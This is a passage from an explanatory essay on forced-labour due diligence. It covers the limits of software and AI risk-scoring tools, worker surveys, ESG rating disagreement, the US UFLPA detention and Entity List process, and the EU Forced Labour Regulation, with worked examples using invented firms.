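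Freedom Collaborative's *Human rights advocates say import bans have long-term benefits for workers* reports that the labour scholar Judy Fudge argues in an openDemocracy article that bans can harm the workers they are meant to protect. Anasuya Syam and Martina Vandenberg respond in openDemocracy's *No market for abuse* that companies shut out of the American market have repaid wages and improved conditions, and that the total recovered may exceed $100 million. A banned supplier can regain access to the market by fixing the problems, which gives it a reason to change that it lacks when a retailer quietly moves its orders elsewhere.

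Guidance for companies therefore favours staying, at least at first. The Ethical Trading Initiative's *Remediation* describes leaving as a last resort and advises companies to stay engaged in most cases where an employer, recruiter or agency imposes the forced labour. Many large brands have not said publicly how they would leave. *Major brands sourcing from China lack public policies on responsible exit*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, found that clothing companies generally disclosed more than electronics companies, though often vaguely, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Apple appeared to have no clear policy.

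### When many false alerts are acceptable

There is a good argument for accepting many false alerts when abuse is common and severe. If 30% of suppliers are violators, the standard cut-off in the example produces 350 false flags but misses 600 violators, so a looser one would be sensible. Even where abuse is rare, a short inquiry is a small burden compared with leaving people trapped. If an inquiry costs €500 and a company would pay €50,000 to uncover one case of withheld passports, it should follow up any flag with more than a 1% chance of being right. That includes the extra flags from the looser cut-off, 2% of which are right.

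The argument holds only if a flag starts an inexpensive inquiry rather than ending a contract. Suppose each supplier has 400 workers, like the imaginary Tarsin, and the company drops all 575 flagged suppliers. It would cut ties with 80 violators, which employ 32,000 people, and 495 honest suppliers, which employ 198,000. That is about six honest suppliers for every violator. A stricter cut-off would lower the ratio to two to one, but the company would then miss half of the violators.

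Greater accuracy would not fully solve this problem, because if the company stopped buying from the 80 violators, their workers could lose their jobs without getting their passports or wages back. Dropping a supplier is easier to justify when a government imposes the forced labour, since a clothing buyer has little influence over a state programme. The company would still need evidence that the supplier takes part in it.

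An inquiry can also do harm. Limbu said that ATA officials took him to a police station after he had shared information with activists, and that officers beat him there. ATA confirmed that it took him to the station but denied the beating. If Kestrel Bay forwarded the news story to Tarsin's managers and asked for an explanation, they might try to find whoever had spoken to the journalist. It would be safer to start with invoices and recruitment records, and to arrange confidential interviews away from the mill before telling its managers what the complaint was.

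## Who decides what counts as a human-rights risk

Suppose Kestrel Bay has two worrying suppliers and can investigate only one this month. Tarsin Spinning may be withholding the passports of 20 of its 400 workers. Pellam Dyeing, another invented firm, very probably owes unpaid overtime to 300 of its 400. To choose, the retailer needs facts and a judgment about which harm matters more. If it relies on a monitoring tool's ranking, the tool's developer has already made that judgment.

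### How a change of weights reverses a ranking

Imagine that the tool rates the severity and the likelihood of each abuse out of 100 and combines the two in a weighted average.

| | Tarsin Spinning | Pellam Dyeing |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 90 | 40 |
| Likelihood | 30 | 90 |
| Score with equal weights | 60 | 65 |
| Score with 70% on severity | 72 | 55 |

Pellam ranks first with equal weights, and Tarsin ranks first once the weight on severity exceeds about 55%. Both weightings are reasonable. With equal weights, the investigator goes first to where abuse is more likely to be found. A heavier weight on severity is closer to Principle 24 of the UN Guiding Principles, under which companies that cannot address every harm at once should begin with the most severe, although it does not give a percentage.

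Even if the two ratings are multiplied, the ranking still depends on how the developer rates each abuse. Tarsin would score 27 (90 × 0.3) and Pellam 36 (40 × 0.9), but if the developer had rated unpaid overtime at 25 instead of 40, Pellam would score 22.5 and fall to second place.

More evidence would help Kestrel Bay judge how likely each abuse is. If investigators confirmed both, the retailer could ignore the likelihood rating, but it would still have to compare 20 withheld passports at Tarsin with 300 workers' unpaid overtime at Pellam. The commentary on the Principles bases severity on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to put right. Tarsin's abuse is graver, but Pellam's affects more people. If the retailer added up the harm per person, Tarsin would come first only if one withheld passport counted as more harm than 15 cases of unpaid overtime, and no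 data from either factory could settle whether it should.

### Other choices inside a score

Developers also decide which rights to score. NomoGaia's *Sustainability Software for HRDD* (2026), which draws on the experience of human-rights practitioners, reports that platforms score only some rights for each industry and treat telecoms companies as posing no risk of forced labour, child labour or pollution from electronic waste. That may be true of a company that only runs a network, but AT&T and Verizon also sell and dispose of large amounts of hardware.

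Providers disagree about which sources to trust. According to NomoGaia, the compliance-software company Assent relies on declarations and product documents from suppliers. Sayari's *Securing the $10 Trillion AI Supply Chain* (2026) states that "self-reported data isn't evidence" and that primary-source records are. Sayari sells such records, which also have limits. A company register can show who owns Tarsin but not where its workers' passports are. The mill could be asked about the passports in a questionnaire, but it would have a strong reason to lie.

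A supplier's rating also depends on how long a tool counts old evidence. If the news story about Tarsin is four years old, a tool that drops allegations after three years will clear the mill, while one that keeps them for ten may penalise it long after it has changed. Tools may not apply the same time limit to favourable evidence. NomoGaia warns that a supplier could get a low risk rating for a one-paragraph anti-trafficking statement from 2012, because the software checks only that a policy exists.

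Country risk ratings raise a question of fairness as well as accuracy. A single rating for India covers both Kashmir, which has an armed conflict, and the peaceful hill town of Shimla. A mining trader registered in Switzerland can get a low-risk rating even if its mines are in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Better maps and addresses would fix both errors, but someone would still have to decide whether a mill that uses no forced labour should lose points because its neighbours do.

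A rating system also needs a rule for missing information. In another of NomoGaia's examples, a small Canadian firm with no website could be rated "high" risk because the software finds no policies. Counting missing information against a firm encourages disclosure, but it favours firms that can afford to write reports.

Researchers could narrow some of these choices by measuring, for example, how often suppliers answer questionnaires truthfully or how long abuse usually continues after a news report. A company would still have to weigh false positives against missed abuse.

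### How far providers disagree

The best evidence on disagreement comes from ratings made for investors. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six providers' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of the same 924 companies, using 2014 data. The correlation between two providers' ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. For the social part, which includes labour and human rights, it averaged 0.42. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99.

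To find out why, the researchers sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories and split the disagreement into three sources. Differences in how providers measured the same category accounted for 56%. One provider might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. Differences in which categories providers covered accounted for 38%, and differences in weights for only 6%.

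Weights can matter more than the last figure might suggest. These ratings combine dozens of categories, so changing a few weights may have little effect overall, but the order of two suppliers can depend on a single weight. Leaving out a category also gives it a weight of zero. Only two of the six providers had a category for unions. It carried real weight in one provider's ratings, but its estimated weight in the other's was close to zero. Two providers had no separate category for either unions or collective bargaining, although all six covered labour practices in general.

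Some of the disagreement is probably error. Whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board is public record, yet the correlation between providers' scores on that question was only 0.59. On indigenous rights, two providers' scores were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other. Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which a company that scored well in one category tended to get higher scores from the same provider in the others.

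Better data would reduce such errors but would not produce full agreement. A credit rating predicts whether a borrower will default, which anyone can check afterwards. In a later summary, *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) notes that ESG ratings have no such single measurable outcome and expects the divergence to persist. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that noisy ratings still contain a signal, especially for the link with stock returns, but a signal about share prices is little help in judging whether workers have their passports. The researchers opposed standardising the ratings because that would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate.

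Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison of supplier-screening tools. NomoGaia points out that the tools are proprietary, which makes it hard for researchers to get access to them. Disagreement between these tools could well be worse, since a spinning mill publishes far less than a listed company.

### Technology firms as interpreters of the law

The law leaves many of these choices open. In *Corporate Accountability by Algorithm* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Galit Sarfaty, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, argues that technology firms increasingly make them. When a provider determines what counts as a human-rights risk, how severe it is and which risks take priority, it helps interpret the legal norm of human-rights due diligence. Sarfaty interviewed representatives of technology firms, consultants and human-rights advocates, and carried out case studies of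 Sayari and Assent.

The argument is that this disrupts corporate accountability in three connected ways. Companies delegate legal judgments to technology firms and their proprietary models. This privatises human rights, because a commercial product then defines what protecting them involves. It also gives less weight to engagement with stakeholders, such as workers, communities and others affected by the company's business. For example, if a model has already ranked Tarsin below Pellam, the workers at Tarsin have had no say in how heavily passports counted in the ranking.

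One provider, Sayari, interpreted the law in its marketing. It advertised a session for teams that deal with the American law on goods from Xinjiang, the EU Deforestation Regulation and the EU due-diligence directive, and said all three demand "verified provenance, not inferred mapping". That fits the first two, which regulate goods, but not the directive, which starts with scoping to find the areas where harm is most likely. A retailer that accepted Sayari's reading might spend its budget on tracing every bale of cotton instead of talking to people in those few areas.

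Assent influences the questions that suppliers are asked. Corporate Compliance Insights, a news site for compliance staff, lists the company's director of corporate responsibility, Sarah Carpenter, as chair of the working group for the Slavery and Trafficking Risk Template. NomoGaia notes that platforms may send this standard questionnaire to suppliers by default. A shared template spares suppliers from answering a different form for every customer, and Carpenter previously supported the International Labour Organization's work on labour rights in Bangladesh. Still, an employee of a firm that sells compliance software leads the group responsible for a form that many suppliers will receive.

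Private bodies were interpreting human-rights standards before these tools existed. Sarfaty and Deberdt (2023) made a similar argument about the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body. They said its tools let corporations influence the meaning of due diligence and govern suppliers "at a distance". Backer and McQuilla, in *The algorithmic law of business and human rights*, describe human-rights ratings as a form of private transnational law. Social auditors have also long decided in practice what counts as a decent factory, and the Guiding Principles make companies responsible for assessing their own effects on people.

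These judgments can now be harder to inspect. Critics can read a published audit standard and object to it, but they cannot see the weights inside a proprietary model. NomoGaia found that one platform still rated the sustainability performance of Hoshine, a Chinese silicon producer, as "good" a year after American customs had put it on a list of sanctioned entities. Outsiders could not tell whether the rating was out of date or the platform had given forced labour little weight.

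Courts and regulators can overrule a provider's interpretation. In the EU, however, companies will not have to comply with the directive until July 2029, so their habits may be well established before a judge reviews any of those habits.

### How the tools change engagement with workers

Eller and Duval (2026) focus mainly on Sarfaty's point about engagement in *The “Digital Turn” of Value Chain Due Diligence Regulation*. They studied providers' public material from March 2024 to September 2025, attended six industry events, and held 12 conversations with developers, company representatives, corporate users and regulators. They distinguish tools for asking workers questions from tools for inferring workers' problems from data.

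Ulula, founded in Canada and now owned by the ratings company EcoVadis, surveys workers by mobile phone, as does the Dutch firm &Wider. An &Wider survey has 20 simple questions and takes about five minutes. Workers listen in their own language and answer by pressing 1, 2 or 3, so they do not need to read. Nobody can trace the answers to an individual. Both companies use software to look for patterns that suggest tampering.

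Surveys reach workers directly, but Eller and Duval argue that the provider controls how the answers are interpreted. The provider writes the questions, selects who answers them and converts the answers into a grade or colour for the customer's dashboard. If the survey at Orrin Garments included no question about night shifts, the factory could be rated green while its staff were working through the night.

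Prewave, an Austrian company, uses software to infer risks by searching news, social media and public databases for signs of trouble and linking them to particular suppliers. A worker who complains online about unpaid wages can become a source of data without knowing it. Prewave also offers a whistleblowing system, but Eller and Duval think it plays a very limited role, if any, in the risk analysis. Suppliers can improve their scores by uploading documents. An accredited certificate earns a site a score of 100 in the relevant category, even though the Ali Enterprises factory would have had a certificate when it burned down.

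The UN's guidance describes engagement as dialogue in which a company hears, understands and responds to people's concerns. Scraping complaints from social media does not meet that description, and a survey with three buttons barely does. Eller and Duval also worry about collective representation, because both kinds of tool treat workers as individuals and bypass unions. If a mill is holding twenty workers' passports, each worker can report it by phone, but a union could negotiate for the passports to be returned and check that they were.

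Eller and Duval also argue that providers answer to the companies that pay them, while workers receive little or nothing for the information that providers sell. Lea Esterhuizen, chief executive of the provider &Wider, has herself warned of "extractive" data collection that brings workers no tangible follow-up. Eller and Duval want regulators to treat digital tools as a complement to two-way consultation, not a replacement for it. They also call for public funding for tools run by unions or civil society, and want workers either to keep control of their data or to have it become a shared public resource.

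The study shows how three products work and how their providers present them. It describes its findings as indicative, and it does not compare what happened to workers at factories with and without the tools.

### The case for the tools

Visiting suppliers in person is slow and expensive, and few companies could do it several tiers up. Finney (2026), in *Power With Principles*, published by the trade association techUK, argues that forced labour deep in a supply chain is hard to uncover with traditional audits alone and that AI can help. Ulula claims to have engaged 4.5 million people at 4,600 workplaces. &Wider claims "visibility" of 38 million workers but lists only 1,086 suppliers, or about 35,000 workers for each, so the figure presumably includes many people it never surveyed. Even so, an anonymous call can reach a worker whom an auditor would have interviewed in the manager's office,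 or not at all.

Software also applies the same rule to every supplier, while an analyst may be harsher on some days or more lenient towards a mill owner they like. A fixed rule can be consistently wrong, but if the provider discloses it, others can find the error and correct it for every supplier at once.

Buyers are not the only ones who can use these tools. NGOs use them to trace goods to brands, and unions can use Open Supply Hub's map to find out whom a factory supplies. Authorities often receive more due-diligence reports from companies than their staff can read. *AI in human rights due diligence reporting monitoring*, a preprint, compares twelve regulations to see how lawmakers could make these reports easier to check with AI.

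NomoGaia criticizes platforms but accepts that they help store supplier data, contact suppliers and decide which ones to examine first. It often finds it cheaper to buy the basic version and hire staff for the rest.

### Whether scores replace engagement

The displacement claim is that companies look at scores instead of talking to the people affected. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Growing concerns over pitfalls of digital & AI tool use in due diligence* lists a related concern, that tools put sleek dashboards ahead of people's experiences.

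NomoGaia reports that some companies stop at the initial risk screen and write their modern-slavery statements from it, without meaningfully engaging with suppliers. It also describes companies that pay for a score and then for training that improves the score, while nobody checks whether conditions have changed. But NomoGaia gives no figures for how common these practices are, and it specialises in the kind of fieldwork it recommends.

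A proper test of the claim would compare how often companies consulted workers before and after adopting a tool. Without that comparison, the tools may be blamed for a problem they did not cause. Disclosure laws let companies do very little, with or without software. The EU's 2026 amendments narrowed both the definition of stakeholders and the stages at which companies must consult them. According to Eller and Duval, the German Act requires no consultation.

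Re:Structure Lab's *Beyond Paper Compliance* (2026) concludes that older methods such as audits, supplier codes and disclosure reports have not fundamentally reduced exploitation either. A company loses something important if it replaces a visit by a trusted local union with a Prewave score, but it probably gains if it replaces an annual form with anonymous phone surveys. The evidence suggests that such displacement is a real risk at some companies, but not that it is the usual result of buying a tool.

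### Abuses that leave few records

Tools that rely on documents and online data more readily detect harms that leave a digital trace. Eller and Duval give low prices and buyers' purchasing practices as examples of causes that these tools are less able to detect. Company disclosures have a similar slant. Walk Free (2025), an anti-slavery group, found that wages and working hours accounted for half of the incidents that companies disclosed. Such incidents show up in payslips and time sheets, so they may well make up a larger share of disclosures than of actual abuse. Nobody seems to have measured how often monitoring tools miss other kinds of incident, but some gaps are predictable from how the tools collect data.

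Suppressing unions can make a factory look better. Suppose one mill has a union that called two strikes, both reported in the local press, and another mill dismisses anyone who tries to organise. A tool that counts bad news will rate the unionised mill as riskier. The problem is worse if the same score also covers late deliveries, since a strike is a risk to the buyer even when workers are exercising a right. Prewave's definition of risk includes both human rights and logistics. Eller and Duval cite scholars who warn that companies could use such predictions to anticipate and suppress strikes.

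Harassment of women often goes undocumented. A woman may not report a supervisor who controls her shifts, and a local newspaper may not print her account if she does. An anonymous phone survey can ask about harassment, but she may share the phone with her family or doubt that the call is anonymous. Unions and brands have tried another approach in India's Dindigul district. After a young garment worker was killed there, an agreement signed in 2022 gave women trained by their union a role in monitoring harassment on the factory floor.

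Informal workers may be missing from the data altogether. The International Labour Organization estimates that well over half of the world's workers are in informal employment. If Orrin sends shirts out for women to sew on buttons at home, those women will not be on its payroll, meet an auditor at the factory or be included in a survey of its staff. Their homes will not appear as sites in a supply network, so no risk score will cover them, whatever weights the developer chose.

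## Government use and the position of firms wrongly flagged

When a monitoring tool flags Tarsin Spinning, the retailer Kestrel Bay can ask for invoices, wait for better evidence or decide that the tool is wrong. It loses those options if American customs officers stop a container of its shirts at the port. Under the American law on goods from Xinjiang, the officers need only suspect that some of the cotton grew there, and do not have to prove that anyone was forced to work. The importer then has to answer that suspicion or send the shirts elsewhere.

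### How the American presumption works

The United States has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, under section 307 of the Tariff Act, but for a long time the government had to build a case against each producer. It blocked no imports on this ground from 2000 to 2015, according to *The Future of Forced Labor*, a case note from the University of Chicago Law Review.

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which Congress passed in 2021, moved the burden of proof to the importer. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) must presume that forced labour went into any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government blacklist called the Entity List. The Act sets no minimum amount, so it covers a shirt with even a little Xinjiang cotton in its yarn.

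CBP issued new guidance for importers on 9 June 2026. The process runs as follows, as the lawyers McAllister, Akers and colleagues explain in *New Compliance Tools* (2026):

1. CBP picks out a shipment that may have a link to Xinjiang or to a listed company.
2. If CBP suspects a link but has not confirmed it, it may detain or exclude the goods. A detention notice gives the importer 30 days to respond through an online portal.
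3. The importer can request an applicability review, in which it shows that the supply chain lies outside the Act. Alternatively, it can request an exception review, in which it accepts that the Act applies and tries to prove that nobody used forced labour.
4. CBP releases the goods or refuses them entry.

If CBP has already determined that the goods came from Xinjiang or a listed company, it excludes them straight away. The importer can then export them, destroy them, or file a protest with evidence within 180 days.

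In an applicability review, Kestrel Bay would need documents tracing the cotton from, say, an Indian farm through Tarsin's yarn and Velmar's cloth to the shirts. If the cotton is Indian and no firm in the chain is in Xinjiang or on the list, the Act does not apply, even if Tarsin withholds every mill worker's passport.

If the cotton did come from Xinjiang, Kestrel Bay would need an exception. It would have to follow the government's due-diligence guidance, answer all of CBP's questions and produce "clear and convincing" evidence that no stage of production involved forced labour, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities in an ordinary civil case. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that CBP rarely approves such requests. When CBP grants an exception, it must report this to Congress within 30 days, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *DHS Adds 43 Entities to the UFLPA Entity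 List* (2026).

The paperwork is demanding. McAllister and colleagues warn that affidavits, redacted records and untranslated documents are unlikely to satisfy CBP, and that a gap at a single supplier can undermine a whole exception request. Suppose seven firms handled the cotton, and each has a 90% chance of supplying complete records. The chance that all seven do is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

An importer with an entirely lawful supply chain could therefore fail about half the time because one firm kept poor records. Members of a voluntary trusted-trader programme get priority in these reviews, which probably helps large importers most.

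CBP can also act on forced labour unconnected to Xinjiang. The table is based on the summary by McAllister and colleagues.

| Measure | What the government needs | What the importer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold release order | Reasonable suspicion that forced labour helped to make the goods | Export or destroy them, or show within three months that the order does not cover them or that nobody used forced labour |
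| Finding | Probable cause to believe the same | Generally, petition within 30 days if CBP seizes the goods |
| Ban on goods made by North Koreans | Work by North Korean citizens anywhere in the world | Export or destroy them, or protest within 180 days; an exception requires clear and convincing evidence |

A withhold release order would be the natural response to the passports at Tarsin. US Customs and Border Protection issued two such orders in 2024, five in 2025 and four in the first half of 2026. It also modified an order on palm oil after deciding that the forced-labour problems had been remedied, so a producer can regain access by changing how it treats its workers.

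### Who goes on the Entity List

The Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force, a group of agencies chaired by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), decides which companies to list. Grounds for listing include using forced labour in Xinjiang, working with the regional government to recruit or transfer forced labourers, and sourcing materials from the region. According to KPMG's *U.S. DHS updates Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA) Entity List* (2026), the task force made its July 2026 additions because it had "reasonable cause to believe" that the companies met these criteria.

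The government therefore needs much weaker evidence to list a company than an importer needs to get the company's goods admitted. Neither standard has an official percentage, but suppose a 30% chance of forced labour is enough for a listing, and an importer must show that the chance is below 25% to get an exception. A company with a 40% chance could then be listed and its goods kept out, even though it is probably innocent.

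The UFLPA Entity List had 144 entries in January 2025 and did not grow again until 31 July 2026, when the task force added 43 companies, the largest expansion so far. The Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region's *43 Companies Added to UFLPA Entity List* (2026) reports that many of them operate outside Xinjiang, because state programmes transfer Uyghur workers to factories elsewhere in China. A map of Xinjiang factories would miss these firms.

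The gene-sequencing company BGI Group and its affiliates BGI Genomics and MGI Tech followed on 28 October, bringing the total to 190. Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026) reports that the task force found the companies help Xinjiang's government run mass surveillance with genetic data. Surveillance of a minority is a grave abuse, but the Act's criteria concern forced labour. DHS also said that the companies were either sourcing materials from Xinjiang or working with its government to recruit or receive forced labourers, as Tang (2026) reported in *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*. A company would need different evidence to answer each of these two accusations about labour and sourcing.

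BGI Group denied any involvement in forced labour, and China's commerce ministry called the ban "political manipulation". MGI Tech said that it would seek removal from the list and that its American business was a limited part of the whole, according to *3 Chinese genomics companies strongly oppose US blacklisting; 'forced labor' allegations absurd* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A listing would hurt a supplier that depended on American buyers far more, because it would lose them all at once. The EU-wide blacklist that Felbermayr and colleagues have proposed would do the same to a supplier that depended on European buyers.

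### What the detention figures can show

CBP stopped 16,755 shipments under the Act from June 2022 to July 2025, refusing entry to 10,274 and releasing 5,783, according to published government figures cited by Certainty Software, a compliance-software company. The remaining 698 were presumably still awaiting a decision.

CBP's decisions to release or refuse shipments do not always show whether a flag was correct. If every release were a false positive and every refusal a correct flag, CBP's precision would be 64% (10,274 of 16,057 decided cases).

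| Outcome | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| Release after an applicability review | CBP suspected a link that did not exist, or the link existed and false documents concealed it |
| Release after an exception review | The link was real, but the importer proved that nobody used forced labour |
| Refusal | The goods broke the law, or the importer could not get the records, or it decided that the goods were not worth a dispute |

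Even when a release shows that a suspicion was mistaken, the officer was not necessarily careless. Kestrel Bay's invoices may contain information that was not in any record available to CBP. The official dashboard also combines releases after an applicability review with those after an exception review, as Troutman Pepper Locke points out.

The value of the goods suggests that money affects the outcome. By 1 August 2025, CBP had stopped goods worth about $3.7 billion and refused entry to goods worth nearly $900 million, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. Refusals made up about 61% of the stopped shipments but only 24% of their value. Importers of expensive goods may have had cleaner supply chains, but they also had more reason to pay for lawyers and translations.

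The share of stopped shipments that CBP releases has fallen sharply. It averaged about half before 2025, and including 2025 lowers the overall figure to about 35%, according to Mondaq's *The Impacts of Forced Labor Prevention on US Trade Policy*. In the fiscal year from October 2024 to September 2025, CBP stopped about 7,325 shipments and released only 6.5% of them, Troutman Pepper Locke reports. Better targeting alone is unlikely to explain the fall, because CBP would have had to go from being wrong half the time to being almost always right. CBP may also have demanded stronger evidence, and more importers may have given up without contesting its decisions.

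In January 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began to count each import transaction as a separate shipment, which made comparisons over time harder. According to its *Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update* (2026), the agency will archive the old figures without updating them. In July 2026, DHS put the number of refusals since the Act's passage at more than 24,300, worth nearly $1 billion, according to HSToday's *DHS Adds Companies to the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List*. The number had more than doubled in a year while the value rose by only about a tenth, so the new counting method probably explains much of the increase.

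Cheaper goods may also be part of the explanation. McAllister and colleagues count 17,651 detained shipments from October 2024 to April 2026, worth $295 million in total, or about $16,700 each on average. Electronics accounted for about $180 million, and clothing, footwear and textiles for less than $10 million. Tracing every supplier of a $16,700 consignment of car parts could easily cost more than the parts are worth.

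### Why lawmakers worry about falling detentions

In December 2025, DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi (2025) and 11 other House Democrats wrote to DHS and CBP about a steep fall in enforcement. CBP stopped an average of 224 shipments a month from April to August, down from 1,062 a month from November 2024 to March 2025. The earlier months were unusually busy, and the fall from the 2024 average of 383 a month was about 40%.

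The lawmakers suspected that CBP had moved staff to work on the new tariffs. They also asked why the agency's website had first shown 14 stopped shipments for July 2025, then 184 after a journalist enquired. An error that large is a good reason not to rely much on a single month's figures.

Law firms disagree about the trend. Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026) describes a marked decrease in detentions since January 2025, whereas McAllister and colleagues call enforcement in fiscal 2026 "generally in line" with fiscal 2025. Both could be right, because fiscal 2025 includes the record months and the slump that followed. In June 2026, President Trump ordered DHS and the Justice Department to prioritise enforcement against forced-labour imports, and Covington thinks the July listings may signal a new wave of it.

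In a letter of 3 September 2026, four Republicans and four Democrats asked DHS for a briefing on falling detentions in high-risk sectors (Office of Rep. Chris Smith, 2026). They understood that hundreds of proposed additions to the Entity List were still awaiting approval.

A fall in detentions could mean that importers have cleaned up their supply chains, that CBP is looking less hard, or that suppliers have found better routes through other countries. Random checks on unflagged shipments would help to distinguish these possibilities, as random inspections would for fishing vessels.

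### Official tools and the "detective border"

The eight lawmakers also asked how DHS uses AI to check the stated origin of shipments and their supply-chain documents, which suggests that even members who lead the relevant committees wanted to know more about it.

In *US DHS gains access to Pamir forced labour intelligence tool*, Singsit (2026) reported on 9 October that Pamir Solutions had given the DHS office responsible for the Entity List access to its intelligence platform. This came too late to explain the July additions. BGI was listed less than three weeks later, but the timing alone does not show that the platform contributed. Such a platform could help officials find candidates, especially factories outside Xinjiang that receive transferred workers, but officials would still need to check its flags before relying on them for a listing.

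CBP can also test the goods. The June guidance covers isotopic testing, in which a laboratory measures chemical traces that cotton absorbs from local water and soil, then compares them with samples from known regions. A test can contradict an invoice that lists India as the cotton's origin, and can suggest that a mill has mixed cotton from several places, but it cannot show how the pickers were treated.

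In August 2026, the White House trade office described a much larger plan for an AI-powered "detective border" to catch Chinese goods that reach the United States through other countries to avoid duties. Bloomberg's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) reports that the system would compare shipments with past routes, check whether a factory could have produced what it exports, trace who owns it, and analyse packaging and X-ray images. The supply-chain firm Exiger supplied a mid-range estimate of $75 billion in illegally rerouted goods for the year to February 2026.

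Bloomberg also notes that it is unclear how much of the shift in trade is illicit. Many companies moved production out of China after Trump's first-term tariffs, often to new Chinese-owned factories in Vietnam or Cambodia. On a trade map, a new factory that makes shirts can look much like a warehouse that only relabels them, because in both cases exports from China to Vietnam rise, followed by exports from Vietnam to the United States. Checks on production capacity would help, but the records for a fast-growing factory may be out of date.

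A tool built for tariffs can also miss goods that the Act bans. Customs rules usually treat a shirt sewn in Bangladesh as Bangladeshi, even if the cotton came from Xinjiang. A system that looks only for false declarations of origin would clear it because the declaration is accurate, although the Act bans the shirt.

### The European Union's approach

The EU Forced Labour Regulation, adopted in 2024, bans companies from selling in the EU, or exporting from it, any product made with forced labour. It applies to companies of every size and to both imports and goods made in the EU. Enforcement starts on 14 December 2027, as McLoughlin (2026) notes in *How auto supply chains should prepare for EUFLR compliance*.

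Under this law, the authorities bear the burden of proof and must establish forced labour before they can ban a product. The European Commission leads the investigation when the suspected forced labour is outside the EU, and a national authority leads it when it is inside. The authority first asks the company what it has done to identify and address the risk. It opens a formal investigation only if it has a substantiated concern. The European Parliament had wanted to reverse the burden of proof for goods from high-risk areas, but the final law left this out.

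The authority's burden is lighter when a company withholds information or obstructs the investigation, because the authority may then decide on whatever other facts are available. For example, a Chinese mill could not block a decision by refusing to answer questions about its cotton.

The Regulation also provides for a public database of forced-labour risks, including state-imposed forced labour, in particular regions and product groups. The database therefore does not provide evidence about a particular mill. The American Entity List, by contrast, names companies and has immediate legal effect.

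The Commission published its guidance on the Regulation soon after CBP issued its own. Steptoe's *Human Rights Due Diligence vs Documentary Compliance* finds that the two texts take different views of compliance. An American importer mainly needs records tracing its goods, while a European one should be able to show how it looks for and responds to forced labour. According to the Business and Human Rights Centre, campaign groups and trade unions welcomed the Commission's guidance and new online portal but wanted both strengthened.

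Suppose US and EU authorities receive the same tip that Kestrel Bay's shirts contain Xinjiang cotton. US authorities could hold the shirts at the port until Kestrel Bay disproved the link, while in the EU the shirts would stay on sale until an authority had enough evidence to ban them. The American system therefore harms the retailer and its suppliers when the tip is wrong. Under the European system, shirts that do contain Xinjiang cotton would reach customers in the meantime, and authorities might never gather enough evidence to stop them.

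### What a wrongly flagged firm can do

The importer has the best chance of correcting a mistaken detention, because it receives the notice and can submit evidence. Tarsin would be in a weaker position because CBP deals with the importer, even though Tarsin holds the records that could clear the yarn. If Kestrel Bay shipped the shirts elsewhere and bought yarn from another mill, Tarsin would lose the business without getting a decision in its favour.

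A company on the Entity List can ask the task force to remove it by providing information showing that it does not meet the criteria, or no longer does. The member agencies then vote on the request. This is difficult if the company does not know why it is on the list. The Chinese printer maker Ninestar alleged in a lawsuit (*Amended Complaint*, 2023) that the government does not explain individual listings, either in its announcements or privately to the companies.

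A firm listed through mistaken identity may be unable to correct the error unless it knows the reasons for its listing. In a hypothetical case, the task force has evidence against Velmar Textile Mills but lists Velmar Textiles, an unrelated firm. Velmar Textiles could send years of spotless payroll records without addressing the error, because it would not know that the allegation concerned a factory in another city. Names on the real list sometimes need correcting. In November 2024, the U.S. Department of Homeland Security (2024) removed an alias from one entry, and in an August 2026 notice it made technical corrections to two others. These changes do not show that the government had barred the wrong company, but a wrong alias could lead an importer or a customs officer to stop another firm's goods.

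Ninestar brought the first dispute under the Act to reach a federal court. It went to the US Court of International Trade without first asking the task force to remove it from the list, and argued that the listing was arbitrary. On 27 February 2024, Judge Gary Katzmann refused to suspend the listing while the case continued. JD Supra's *The Court of International Trade Rules* reports that the judge found Ninestar unlikely to win, and that the other three factors the court weighs also favoured the government. Actionable Intelligence's *CIT Orders Ninestar to Say When It Will File Delisting Petition* (2024) reports that two months later the court told the company to say when it would file a removal request. A wrongly listed company should therefore expect to go through the task force before a court will rule on its case.

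Camel Group, a Chinese maker of car batteries, asked to be removed, and the task force refused in September 2024. Camel challenged the refusal before the US Court of International Trade, arguing that the task force had no authority to reject a removal request merely because it had reasonable cause to believe the allegations, and that it had misread what the Act means by goods or workers coming "out of" Xinjiang. The lawsuit drew on the agency's record, which included a memorandum about the refusal, so a company that goes to court can learn more than the public announcement contains.

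In August 2026, the US trade court ordered the task force to reconsider part of its refusal to remove a car-battery company, evidently Camel, from the UFLPA list (Dress, 2026, *US trade court partially remands forced labor ruling under UFLPA*). This was a partial success for the company after almost two years, because the task force can still reach the same result.

Kingtom Aluminio, an aluminium producer in the Dominican Republic, has done better against a different measure, a forced-labour finding that CBP issued under section 307. In September 2025, the US Court of International Trade (2025) cancelled the finding and sent the matter back to CBP. The case did not involve the Xinjiang presumption, so it offers only limited encouragement to companies on the Entity List.

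In such cases the judges review whether the agency followed the law and had adequate grounds, but they do not investigate the factory. Neither Kingtom's victory nor Ninestar's defeat therefore proves whether the company's workers were coerced, and court decisions are no better than release figures for measuring how often the government is wrong.

### Is a presumption fair?

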